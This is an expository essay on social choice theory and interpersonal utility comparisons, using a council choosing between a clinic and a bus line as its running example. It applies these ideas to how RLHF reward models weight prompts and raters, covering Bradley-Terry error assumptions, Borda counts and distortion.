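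A theorem due to the economists Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts describes the rules that remain. Suppose the planner ignores people's names, counts a gain for everyone as an improvement, and ranks states continuously, so that tiny changes in utility don't cause jumps in the ranking. Then the planner must choose one position, such as worst-off or second-worst-off, and judge each state by the utility of whoever holds that position in it. The theorem allows any position, including the best-off. A council that judges by the worst-off person would build the clinic even if the bus line were worth 9 million to Jonas instead of 9.

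In 1977, d'Aspremont and Gevers identified conditions that single out leximin, a refinement of the worst-off rule that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person, and so on up. Their theorem applies when there are at least three people, and it uses three conditions besides level comparability and ignoring names. The first is that a change is an improvement if it benefits one person and makes nobody else worse off. The second is that people whom a change doesn't affect have no influence on whether it is good. The third is that, in at least one case, narrowing the gap between two people is no worse than leaving it wide.

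Unit comparability instead preserves the ranking by total utility but not the result of the worst-off rule. It allows adding 10 to all of Maya's utilities and nothing to Jonas's, which turns the bus line into (11, 9) and the clinic into (14, 5). The bus line still leads by 1 in total. But Jonas is now the worse-off person under both options, and he prefers the bus line, so the worst-off rule now selects the bus line.

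D'Aspremont and Gevers also proved that, under unit comparability, adding up utilities is the only rule that ignores names and counts gains as improvements. Blackorby and colleagues give a short proof, and for the council it takes three steps:

1. Ignoring names, (1, 9) is as good as (9, 1), and (4, 5) is as good as (5, 4). The council can therefore compare (9, 1) with (5, 4).
2. Zero points don't matter, so it can subtract 5 from the first person's utilities and 1 from the second's. That leaves (4, 0) for the bus line and (0, 3) for the clinic.
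3. Ignoring names again, (0, 3) is as good as (3, 0). The bus line's (4, 0) is better for one person and worse for nobody, so the bus line wins.

If the council is willing to take names into account, it can use a weighted sum instead. With double weight on Maya's utilities, the clinic wins 13 to 11.

Full comparability permits rules that use both levels and differences. For example, the council could count the worse-off person's utility three times and the better-off person's once, giving 12 for the bus line and 17 for the clinic. With three or more people, however, such a rule gives unaffected people some influence, because their utilities help determine who holds which rank. Robert Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if one rules out this influence and keeps d'Aspremont and Gevers's other conditions for leximin, the planner must follow either leximin or the sum of utilities, except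 perhaps when sums are tied. Requiring continuity leaves only the sum, because leximin is not continuous. It prefers (4, 1,000) to (4, 5) but reverses that preference if the 4 in the first pair falls even slightly.

In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) notes that most everyday comparisons concern differences in utility. Someone with a spare concert ticket asks which friend would enjoy the concert most, not which friend is worst off. Harsanyi also shows that anyone who accepts cardinal utilities and comparable levels must accept comparable differences. Suppose Maya with the bus line is exactly as well off as Jonas would be in one state, and Maya with the clinic is exactly as well off as Jonas would be in another. Then the difference in utility between her two states equals the difference between his.

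### Harsanyi's theorem

These results show which rules the council could use if it had comparable numbers. In 1955 Harsanyi argued for adding people's utilities, starting from their preferences over lotteries.

A person's utilities here are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are numbers chosen so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Such numbers exist if the person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which resemble the four assumptions about preferences over models in the previous section. Suppose Maya is indifferent between getting the pool for certain and a lottery with a one-third chance of the clinic and a two-thirds chance of the bus line. Then the pool's utility is a third of the way from the bus line's to the clinic's, which fits her utilities of 1 for the bus line, 2 for the pool and 4 for the clinic. For Jonas,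 the pool should be as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of the clinic and a one-quarter chance of the bus line.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, which here is the council's, satisfies them too.
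- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a Pareto condition.)

It follows that the council must value each state $s$ by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

$$V(s) = w_M\, u_M(s) + w_J\, u_J(s)$$

Here $u_M$ and $u_J$ are Maya's and Jonas's utilities, and $w_M$ and $w_J$ are positive weights. (One could add a constant, but it would make no difference.)

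The argument that the values add resembles the one for prompts. Imagine two more states. The council could build nothing, which would leave Maya at 1 and Jonas at 5. Or it could find more money and build both the bus line and the clinic, for utilities of 4 and 9. A fifty-fifty lottery between the bus line and the clinic gives Maya an average of 2.5 and Jonas an average of 7. A fifty-fifty lottery between both projects and neither gives them the same averages. Since both people are indifferent between the two lotteries, the council has to be indifferent as well, so

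$$V(\text{bus line}) + V(\text{clinic}) = V(\text{both}) + V(\text{neither})$$

Extending the argument to other lotteries shows that $V$ is a weighted sum.

Economists have objected to two of the premises. In 1967, Peter Diamond questioned whether a social ranking should satisfy expected utility theory. If the bus line and the clinic are equally good, the theory implies that a coin toss between them is as good as either, but many people would find the coin toss fairer. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont questioned the Pareto condition. People may be the best judges of their own tastes, but their beliefs about what a clinic would achieve do not deserve the same deference.

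A council that accepts all three premises still doesn't know the weights. The bus line is better if $4w_J$ exceeds $3w_M$, and the clinic is better if $4w_J$ is less than $3w_M$. For example, the bus line is better if a unit of Maya's utility counts as much as 1.2 units of Jonas's, and the clinic is better if it counts as much as 1.5. Both choices satisfy every premise. The council can always turn the weighted sum into a plain sum by multiplying each person's utilities by that person's weight, since this changes none of that person's choices. But the resulting plain sum is no evidence that the council treats people equally. Greaves accepts this objection and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

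*Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a passage in which Harsanyi claims that equal weights need no further ethical assumption. He imagined someone who judges states while having an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. With the council's numbers, this person would expect 5 from the bus line and 4.5 from the clinic. But to calculate these averages, the person must already have put Maya's life with the clinic and Jonas's life with the bus line on one scale, and the equal chances don't convert one person's units into another's.

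Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities describe preferences over lotteries and may not measure welfare. Suppose each person's welfare is the square root of their number in the table. The original numbers would still predict all of Maya's and Jonas's choices among lotteries. But total welfare would be 4 with the bus line and about 4.24 with the clinic, so a utilitarian would build the clinic even though the equally weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem is higher for the bus line.

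Harsanyi replied that Sen would let these utilities determine policy but refuse to call them welfare, and he considered this an elaborate disguise for utilitarianism. Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not clearly refer to one cardinal scale rather than another. If so, Harsanyi was free to settle their meaning, and the dispute is more about words than substance.

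Even if the objection is right, a council that accepts the premises must maximize some weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, whatever it calls them. The name matters more if someone has another way to measure welfare and the two measures disagree.

### Facts, values or neither

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that neither observation nor introspection can provide a scientific basis for comparing people's utilities. We can observe that Maya prefers the clinic and Jonas the bus line, but not whose satisfaction is greater. Robbins still accepted such comparisons in economic policy if people openly treated them as value judgments, as Drakopoulos (1989) notes in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), a reprint of a 1938 comment, Robbins calls the practical implications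 of the disagreement "very slender".

Some of Robbins's readers went further and tried to give policy advice without comparing people's utilities at all. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. As Drakopoulos points out, this avoids comparisons only if the winners actually pay. If Jonas gets his bus line and Maya gets no compensation, the council has put his gain ahead of hers. Drakopoulos adds that progressive taxation and national insurance also rely on comparisons, so economists who rejected comparisons in theory tolerated policies that depended on them.

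Harsanyi's answer to Robbins was that we compare other people's utilities by ordinary inference from what we know about them. People differ in what they enjoy because of their genes, education and experience. If we could list all these causes, one function would give everyone's utility:

$$U_i(A) = V(A_i, R_i)$$

Here $A_i$ stands for person $i$'s resources and circumstances in state $A$, and $R_i$ for the psychological characteristics that explain $i$'s tastes. To compare Maya with Jonas, one imagines having her circumstances and psychological characteristics, and then his. Despite his earlier view, Arrow discussed such judgments under the name "extended sympathy" and used them to compare levels of utility. Harsanyi used them to compare differences in utility as well.

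Harsanyi admits that we know little about the function $V$ and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He notes that an outsider may never find out whether people who claim to love a very obscure kind of abstract art really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. But he argues that an unreliable judgment can still be meaningful, and that few moral and political decisions depend on such hard cases.

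The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that this answer fails if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a Hausman-approved summary of his 1995 article of the same title, gives his reasons. Psychological laws may explain why Maya came to want a clinic and Jonas a bus line, but they don't provide a common measure of how well each preference is satisfied. Asking which life an observer would prefer doesn't help either. An observer might want to be Jonas because Jonas is nobler, which doesn't show that he is better off. An observer who wants to be Jonas because he is better off has already made the comparison.

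Hausman allows one exception. If everyone's preferences have a top and a bottom and a cardinal scale in between, people at the top of their own scales are equally satisfied, and so are people at the bottom. Comparisons then have to put each person's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. But this scale ranks people who can imagine great bliss as worse off than people with modest imaginations in the same circumstances, which Hausman finds implausible. He concludes that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that his arguments for the 0-to-1 scale fail. She adds that if a theory of welfare must allow ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories face problems too.

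In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2018) find that preferences between being Maya with a clinic and being Jonas with a bus line are less problematic to make sense of than others had supposed. But they don't think such preferences rescue the view that Hausman attacks.

One could also treat the comparisons as value judgments rather than facts. *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Hammond, 2012) opens with Robbins's remark that such comparisons are "more like judgments of value". In other work, Hammond treats individual welfare as a purely ethical concept. On this view, the council's weights express what it thinks it ought to do for each person, so it doesn't need to know what is in anyone's mind. Hausman objects that value judgments can't determine whose preferences are better satisfied. That objection has less force against Hammond,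 since a council can decide to count Maya's units double without claiming to have measured anything. But then two councils could choose different weights without disagreeing about any fact.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that comparisons of cardinal utility are judgments of fact, even if they are imprecise. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Ng), he asks readers to imagine being bitten by an ant and then being thrown into boiling water. Everyone prefers the bite, and the gap between the bite and the boiling water is obviously far greater than the gap between a bite and no bite. Most people would also agree that one person's wish to avoid the boiling water is at least a hundred times as strong as another's wish to avoid the bite. This example counts against the claim that comparisons are always meaningless, but it is less help to a council choosing between a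 clinic and a bus line.

Ng therefore uses the smallest difference that a person can notice as a common unit. His main axiom is that a change is an improvement if at least half the people notice that they are better off and nobody notices being worse off. (The axiom is slightly different for an odd number of people.) By continuity, total welfare stays the same when half the people become better off by a just unnoticeable step and the other half become worse off by such a step. For example, in a group of four people, A and B might first go up one step while C and D go down one. Then A and C go up one step while B and D go down one. Neither change affects total welfare, and together they leave A two steps higher, D two steps lower, and B and C where they began. A two-step gain for one person therefore always balances a two-step loss for another.

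If the numbers in the council's table count such steps, the bus line wins by 4 to 3. But Jonas may have more steps than Maya only because he notices smaller differences, and it isn't clear why that should give him more influence. Francis Edgeworth, who proposed the unit in 1881, called the equality of such steps a first principle "incapable of proof". Ng derives it from his axiom, but the axiom is a judgment about which changes are good for society, so his unit rests on a value judgment as well as a fact about perception.

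The council may not need exact weights. Sen suggested that comparisons between people can be partial, meaning possible but not very exact. The clinic is better only if a unit of Maya's utility counts for more than 4/3 as much as a unit of Jonas's. If the council is confident that her unit counts for between half and 1.2 times as much as his, it should build the bus line. If it can only narrow the range to between half and double, it can't rank the two projects.

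### From persons to prompts

The council's problem corresponds closely to that of choosing between models:

| Planner | Evaluator of models |
|---|---|
| Person | Prompt |
| Social state | Model |
| How well off a person is in a state | Expected value of a model's response to a prompt |
| A person's preference between two states | A preference label for one prompt |
| Weight on a person's utility | Weight on a prompt |
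| Dictator | A prompt that alone decides which model is better |

Preference labels give the evaluator the kind of information that Arrow allowed the planner. Richer judgments within each prompt correspond to cardinal utilities that cannot be compared between people, and they are insufficient for a similar reason. The uniqueness theorem for prompts allows exactly the same changes to the numbers as unit comparability does.

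The ethical conditions carry over less well to prompts. A planner should plausibly ignore people's names, but an evaluator has no reason to treat requests for a painkiller dose and a birthday poem alike. The proofs that values add also differ. For prompts, the two fifty-fifty mixtures in the proof are the same model. The council's two lotteries are different, because one always builds exactly one project and the other builds both or neither. They are equally good only if the council accepts the Pareto condition. Someone who wants people's fortunes to rise and fall together might prefer the lottery that builds both or neither.

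The most important difference is in how one could find the weights. A single evaluator can reveal the weights between prompts by choosing between whole models. Carla, who values a correct dose ten times as much as a charming poem, would reveal that ratio in a single judgment if she said she was indifferent between a model that always writes the charming poem but gets the dose wrong and one that writes the dull poem but gets the dose right a tenth of the time.

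No choice by Maya or Jonas can reveal the weights between them in this way. Maya chooses the clinic and Jonas the bus line, whatever the weights should be. If Maya gave up the clinic for Jonas's sake, we would learn how much she cares about him, but not how much weight the council should give his utility. The council's choice would reveal the weights it uses, but another council could use different ones, and Maya's and Jonas's choices would not show which council was right.

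## Reading strength of preference from how often people agree

A label records only which response the rater preferred, but a reward model gives each response a numerical score, and training adds these scores up across prompts. The size of the gap between two responses' scores comes from how often labels agree. The fitted gap is about 2.9 if 95% of labels favor one response over the other, and about 0.4 if 60% do. Whether these gaps measure how much it matters to get the better response depends on why raters disagree.

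Suppose for now that all raters judge by one shared utility, such as the developer's, and disagree only because they make mistakes. (If they want different things, the percentage reflects a mixture of tastes as well.)

### Utility plus random error

The logit formula, which becomes the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options, was originally derived from assumptions about choice probabilities, not as a theory of mistakes. Train (2010) recounts in *Logit* that Luce gave this derivation in 1959 and that Marschak showed in 1960 that the assumptions are consistent with people maximizing utility.

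Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, set out the version that researchers now use for language models. Response $y$ to prompt $x$ has utility $u(x,y)$, but a rater perceives $u(x,y) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random error drawn separately for each response. The rater picks whichever response seems better. So $y_1$ wins when

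$$\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)$$

The chance of this depends on how the difference between the two errors is distributed. If each error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the difference follows a logistic distribution, and

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_1) - u(x,y_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the size of the error. This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores equal to $u/\tau$. Other distributions give other formulas and, as Halpern and colleagues note, other training objectives.

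The multiplier that some models give each rater corresponds to $1/\tau$, and here too we can learn only the ratio of the utility difference to the error from the labels. The better response wins 88% of the time whether the difference is 2 and the error is 1, or the difference is 20 and the error is 10. Dong and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting $\tau$ to 1 for simplicity. In *Note on the scale parameter*, Bierlaire warns that the error size still exists even though the data can't identify it. For any given utility difference, the better response's win rate approaches 100% as the error shrinks and 50% as it grows.

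### A spelling fix and a medical answer

Setting one $\tau$ to 1 is harmless. Setting it to 1 on every prompt assumes that raters make errors of the same size on every prompt, measured in the same units of utility. If the error actually varies, a gain of $\Delta u(x)$ on a prompt enters the training objective as

$$\frac{\Delta u(x)}{\tau(x)}$$

so each prompt gets an implicit weight of $1/\tau(x)$. Prompts that are easy to judge count for more.

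Suppose one pair of responses differs only by a spelling fix, and 99% of raters notice it and prefer the corrected version. In another pair, one response gives safer medical advice, but only 70% of raters recognize that it is safer. The fitted gaps are

$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} \approx 4.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85$$

Training therefore gives the spelling fix more than five times as much weight as the safer advice. If the developer has to choose between a model that fixes the spelling and one that gives the safer advice, the first earns a higher average reward unless the medical prompt is at least 5.4 times as common as the spelling prompt.

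If the policy can assign any probabilities, starts at 50% for every response, and trains with a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, it reproduces the raters' percentages, writing the corrected spelling 99% of the time and giving the safer advice 70% of the time.

In the opening example, the evaluator valued a medical correction at 100 and a spelling improvement at 0.2. Those values fit the percentages here only if the error is about 2,700 times as large on the medical prompt as on the spelling prompt. Random slips of attention alone may not explain so large a ratio, but $\tau$ also has to cover everything raters don't know, and a rater who can't tell which dose is dangerous can greatly misjudge the stakes.

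Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly 100% of raters would reject an obvious spelling mistake, and just as many would reject dangerously wrong medical advice if they recognized it as such. The model then assigns both corrections about the same value.

Comparing raters also requires assuming that they are equally prone to error. Suppose the better response matters equally on Ana's prompt and Ben's, but Ana works carefully and picks it 95% of the time, while Ben hurries and picks it 75% of the time. The fitted gaps are 2.9 and 1.1, so Ana's prompt gets 2.7 times the weight of Ben's.

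Social scientists have had this problem when comparing groups of people. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, used a logistic formula to predict promotions among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional published article seemed to raise the odds of promotion by about 8% for men but only about 4% for women. These estimates, like reward scores, are effects divided by the size of the error, so if unmeasured factors varied more in women's careers, the same underlying effect would look smaller for women. Allison then let the error size differ between men and women while keeping the underlying effects equal. The estimated error was 26% smaller for men, and there was no longer significant evidence that any effect differed by sex.

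That result doesn't prove that the effects were equal. A model that lets every effect and the error size differ between groups has no unique solution, so Allison had to assume that at least one effect was the same for men and women. Comparisons between raters or between prompts need a similar assumption.

### When agreement does reveal strength

If the error is the same size everywhere, people's mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are. In the earlier example, Carla and Omar gave identical noiseless labels although they wanted different models. Carla valued a correct dose at 4 and a charming poem at 0.4, and Omar had the values reversed. If each labels the same two pairs many times, with fresh errors of size 1 each time, Carla picks the correct dose 98% of the time and the charming poem 60% of the time. Omar's percentages are the other way round, so a few dozen labels on each pair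 are enough to tell the two apart.

We don't need to know the size of the error. If Carla's error were 2, her percentages would be 88% and 55% and the fitted gaps would be 2 and 0.2, so the dose would still matter ten times as much as the poem. In general, repeated comparisons determine all utility differences up to one common multiplier, leaving one unknown constant per prompt. Whitfill and Slocum's uniqueness theorem leaves exactly the same quantities undetermined, so the comparisons are enough to choose between models.

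Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved an early positive result of this kind for reinforcement learning in general. Their method compares an agent's new behavior with one fixed baseline several times and converts the share of wins into a reward by inverting the error formula. It makes new comparisons only when the reward functions that still fit the data give different values. Any sufficiently robust learning algorithm can then find a nearly optimal policy in as many trial runs as it would need with direct access to rewards. For language models, each prompt would need its own baseline response.

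Wang and colleagues assumed that the developer knows the error formula. They proved that if the developer doesn't know it, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even with only two candidate formulas. The best policy can also be impossible to determine if raters never make mistakes.

The spelling example shows how much the formula can matter. The table below keeps the percentages fixed and changes only the assumed distribution of the difference between the two errors. The last column gives a prediction for three responses to one prompt, where A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time.

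| Distribution of the difference in errors | Value of the spelling fix relative to the safer advice | Predicted share preferring A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.5 times | 90% |
| Normal | 4.4 times | 85.3% |
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | 5.4 times | 84.5% |
| Cauchy, in which extreme errors are common | 44 times | 81% |

The last column suggests a way to learn the formula from the data. Utility differences have to add up, so the step from C to A equals the step from C to B plus the step from B to A. Only some formulas turn the observed percentages into steps that add up.

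In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) uses this fact to show that the developer doesn't need to know the formula. Stretching the differences unevenly would stop them from adding up. So if prompts have at least three responses, and the comparisons cover a rich enough range of differences, any two solutions that fit the choices differ only by a common multiplier and a constant for each prompt. A fixed KL budget makes the multiplier irrelevant too, so Kallus can train the policy without estimating it. Kallus still assumes that the same error formula and error size apply to every prompt.

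### Too few labels, and too much agreement

Real datasets seldom contain the repeated comparisons that these results require. Whitfill and Slocum point out that most have a single label for each pair of responses.

If we fitted the Bradley-Terry model to one such label alone, a larger gap would always make the label more probable, so no finite gap would fit best. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* discusses this problem, which Ford analyzed in 1957. Reward models avoid infinite gaps because the same parameters score many responses and because developers stop training early or penalize extreme scores. The size of each gap depends partly on these choices and partly on which pairs the network treats as similar.

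Suppose raters chose the more cautious response in 70% of a dataset's medical pairs. Raters might split 70 to 30 on every pair, or they might all prefer the cautious response in 70% of the pairs and the bolder one in the rest. With one label per pair, a network that can't distinguish the two kinds of pair fits a gap of 0.85 in both cases.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how well reward models track agreement, using two datasets in which several raters judged each pair. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, excluding pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Most of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, so they were not simple mistakes. Reward models predicted similar score gaps for pairs that divided raters and pairs on which they agreed, even when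 trained on every individual label. This suggests that an ordinary reward model's score gap is a poor guide even to the level of agreement, let alone to strength of preference.

A different problem is that the gap is hard to measure when nearly all raters agree. Agreement of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and agreement of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9. But if we ask 100 raters, all of them will agree 37% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, so a unanimous result hardly distinguishes the two. Measuring the gap behind 99% agreement as precisely as the gap behind 70% takes about 21 times as many labels. Wang and colleagues' guarantee reflects the same difficulty, because it requires more comparisons as the error formula becomes flatter.

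Small mistakes about near-unanimous pairs can also cause large mistakes about other pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with three options, where A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time. If one trained model learns 98.01% for A over B and another learns 99.99%, they differ by only about two percentage points on that pair. But the first model predicts that A and C are evenly matched, while the second predicts that A beats C more than 95% of the time.

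### What the choices cannot confirm

Zhao and colleagues call the error models behind Bradley-Terry mostly unverifiable. They doubt that raters' mistakes are informative about strength of preference when the raters are judging reasoning. They also show that even a known relation between mistakes and strength can be insufficient for inferring strength if it has a different form from the one Bradley-Terry assumes.

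We can test some features of the error by checking whether steps between responses add up, or by estimating the error formula along with the scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) does the latter with a flexible increasing curve. But the normal and logistic formulas differ by less than one percentage point in the last column of the table, so it would take thousands of labels to tell them apart on that pair.

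No such test can measure the relative size of the error on two prompts, because doubling both the utilities and the error on the medical prompt makes that prompt matter twice as much without changing any choice probability.

Assuming the wrong size for the random error can bias estimates of strength even when the assumed shape of its distribution is right. In simulations for *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), the error was logistic but about half as large as the Bradley-Terry model assumed. With another variable's effect fixed to set the scale, the model misestimated one competitor's strength by more than 0.16 on average. A method that did not assume a particular error distribution had almost no bias.

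Even inferring the direction of a preference from choices requires an assumption about error. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that a majority of choices can favor the option with the lower average utility if the error is asymmetric. Suppose a rater compares the same two answers many times, and one of them is breezy. In 80% of the comparisons the rater finds the breezy answer better by 1, and in the other 20% the rater notices a missing warning and finds it worse by 9. The breezy answer wins most of the comparisons but is worse by 1 on average. The Bradley-Terry model excludes this case by assuming symmetric error.

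Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a dataset of risky choices for which the conclusion depended on the assumption about error. Alternatives to expected utility theory explained the data better than it did when economists assumed constant error, but no better when they let the error vary. As a remedy, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose recording response times as well as choices.

Whitfill and Slocum also describe good evidence that agreement is some indication of how strong a preference is. In experiments on perception, people make fewer mistakes when two sounds differ more in loudness. In a 1951 study of bets by Mosteller and Nogee, people chose the better option more consistently as its estimated advantage grew. These findings support inferring a larger difference in value from greater agreement when the choices are similar. They provide much weaker support for comparing a spelling fix with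 medical advice, because the difficulty of the judgment changes along with the stakes. Whitfill and Slocum's own test, which compares fitted scores with money values, also counts against the Bradley-Terry model.

### When no set of scores fits

We have so far assumed that each response has a utility, even if labels can't reveal its scale, but actual choices may not fit any set of scores. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. To fit these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible.

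Developers can still train a reward model on such data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, work out what they get. Instead of assuming utilities, the paper starts from the share of labels that favor each response in each pair. Training then minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} q\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \hat p\big)$$

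where $q$ is how often the pair appears in the data, $p$ is the true share of labels favoring one response, and $\hat p$ is the share that the scores predict. The result is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, with the most common comparisons counting most.

In the three-way example, if all pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If the dataset has no comparisons between A and C, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly and put A 1.4 above C. The reward model then predicts that 80% of raters prefer A to C, although two-thirds prefer C. The scores therefore depend on which pairs are labeled, even when raters' preferences stay the same. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines a similar score that weights all pairs equally, which removes this dependence but requires an estimate for every pair.

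Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the result with artificial data. They built two sets of preferences, one that fitted the Bradley-Terry model and one that did not, and chose them so that the closest Bradley-Terry fit was the same for both. After about 131,000 comparisons, the learned scores for both sets had approached the same target. The predicted percentages were off by an average of 2.8 points for the first set and 6.6 for the second. Someone who looked only at the scores could not tell that they described the second set badly.

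The closest-fitting scores can even reverse the raters' average preference between two groups of responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in two groups. On average, the log-odds of the raters' choices favor the first group, but the fitted scores are higher for the second. The preferences in the example are deliberately odd and include a cycle, so the example proves that a reversal is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

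Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the Bradley-Terry model is certain to fit. If, for each prompt, a dataset's winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources, the correct score of a response is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ is how often the source of winners produces it and $p_-$ is how often the source of losers does. A developer can arrange this by using one model to write good responses and another to write bad ones. But if the good model writes a certain response ten times as often as the bad one, its score is 2.3, whether it corrects a comma or prevents a poisoning. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the scores measure strength of preference.

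Accuracy tests don't show it either, since they usually measure only whether the reward model ranks pairs correctly. In another experiment with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. This erased the relative sizes of the differences, but the models learned the order more accurately, especially from small datasets, because no two responses were nearly tied.

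Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fit badly when the winning response is an edited version of the losing one, because the two are then far from independent. Fixing a spelling mistake is one such edit.

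## Pooling raters who want different things

Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer response A to response B, and 30% strongly prefer B. The larger group values A at 1 more than B, and the smaller group values it at 10 less, so A is worse by 2.3 on average. If each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, A still wins 51.2% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on the pooled labels scores it higher. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the resulting loss in average utility has no upper limit. If the smaller group valued A at 1,000 less than B, A would still win 51.2% of comparisons.

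The previous section treated disagreement as error among raters who share one utility. In that case, enough labels on each pair can show how strong the preference is. When raters want different things, more labels may not help. A rater with a preference of 10 is almost certain to vote for the favored response, so increasing that preference to 1,000 barely changes the vote count.

### What the fitted scores measure

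With more than two responses to a prompt, the fitted scores put the responses in the order of their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others in pairwise comparisons. For a response $y$, it is

$$B(y) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\, P(y \succ y')$$

where $\mu(y')$ is how often the response $y'$ turns up as an opponent in the data, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. (A response counts as beating itself half the time.)

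Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, discovered the link between this rule and RLHF. It follows from the way the Bradley-Terry model fits data. Training raises a response's score if the response wins more often than the scores predict, and lowers it if the response wins less often. At the best fit, predicted and actual wins are equal for every response:

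$$\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = B(y)$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for all responses, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. This assumes that the reward model can give every response its own score and that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. Only the order of the responses is guaranteed to match their Borda counts, although Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes DPO as favoring responses in proportion to those counts.

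Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which this order is a bad guide. Three equally common types of rater judge summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

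The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, because in each pairing type C and one of the other types are more likely to choose it. The reward model therefore ranks it first, although only type C likes it best, and only slightly.

A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses it is compared with. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, half the raters value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, 5, against 4.5 for the first. If the third response makes up 2% of the data and the other two are equally common, the second response gets the highest Borda count. If the third makes up 4%, the first response gets the highest. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data in the same proportions would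 not reverse the result.

To see how often this might happen, Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for groups of respondents from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then calculated Borda counts for simulated comparisons between the answer options. Changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda order for 306 of the questions and the winner for 136. The estimates assume a particular model of random choice, so they show that the problem can arise with realistic disagreements, but not how often it occurs in preference datasets.

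### Distortion and the assumptions behind it

Both examples use average utility as the standard. Shirali and colleagues give a reason for this. Labels can reveal each type's utilities only up to an added constant, and weighted sums are the only rules whose rankings don't depend on these constants. Under a rule that favors the worst-off group, for example, changing the constants can change the ranking. Weighting the types equally is a further choice, which they regard as a social and political question.

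Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 might deliver only half of the best achievable average utility, but never less.

Comparing raters requires two assumptions. Gölz and colleagues assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that rater $i$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

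$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(y_1) - u_i(y_2))\big)$$

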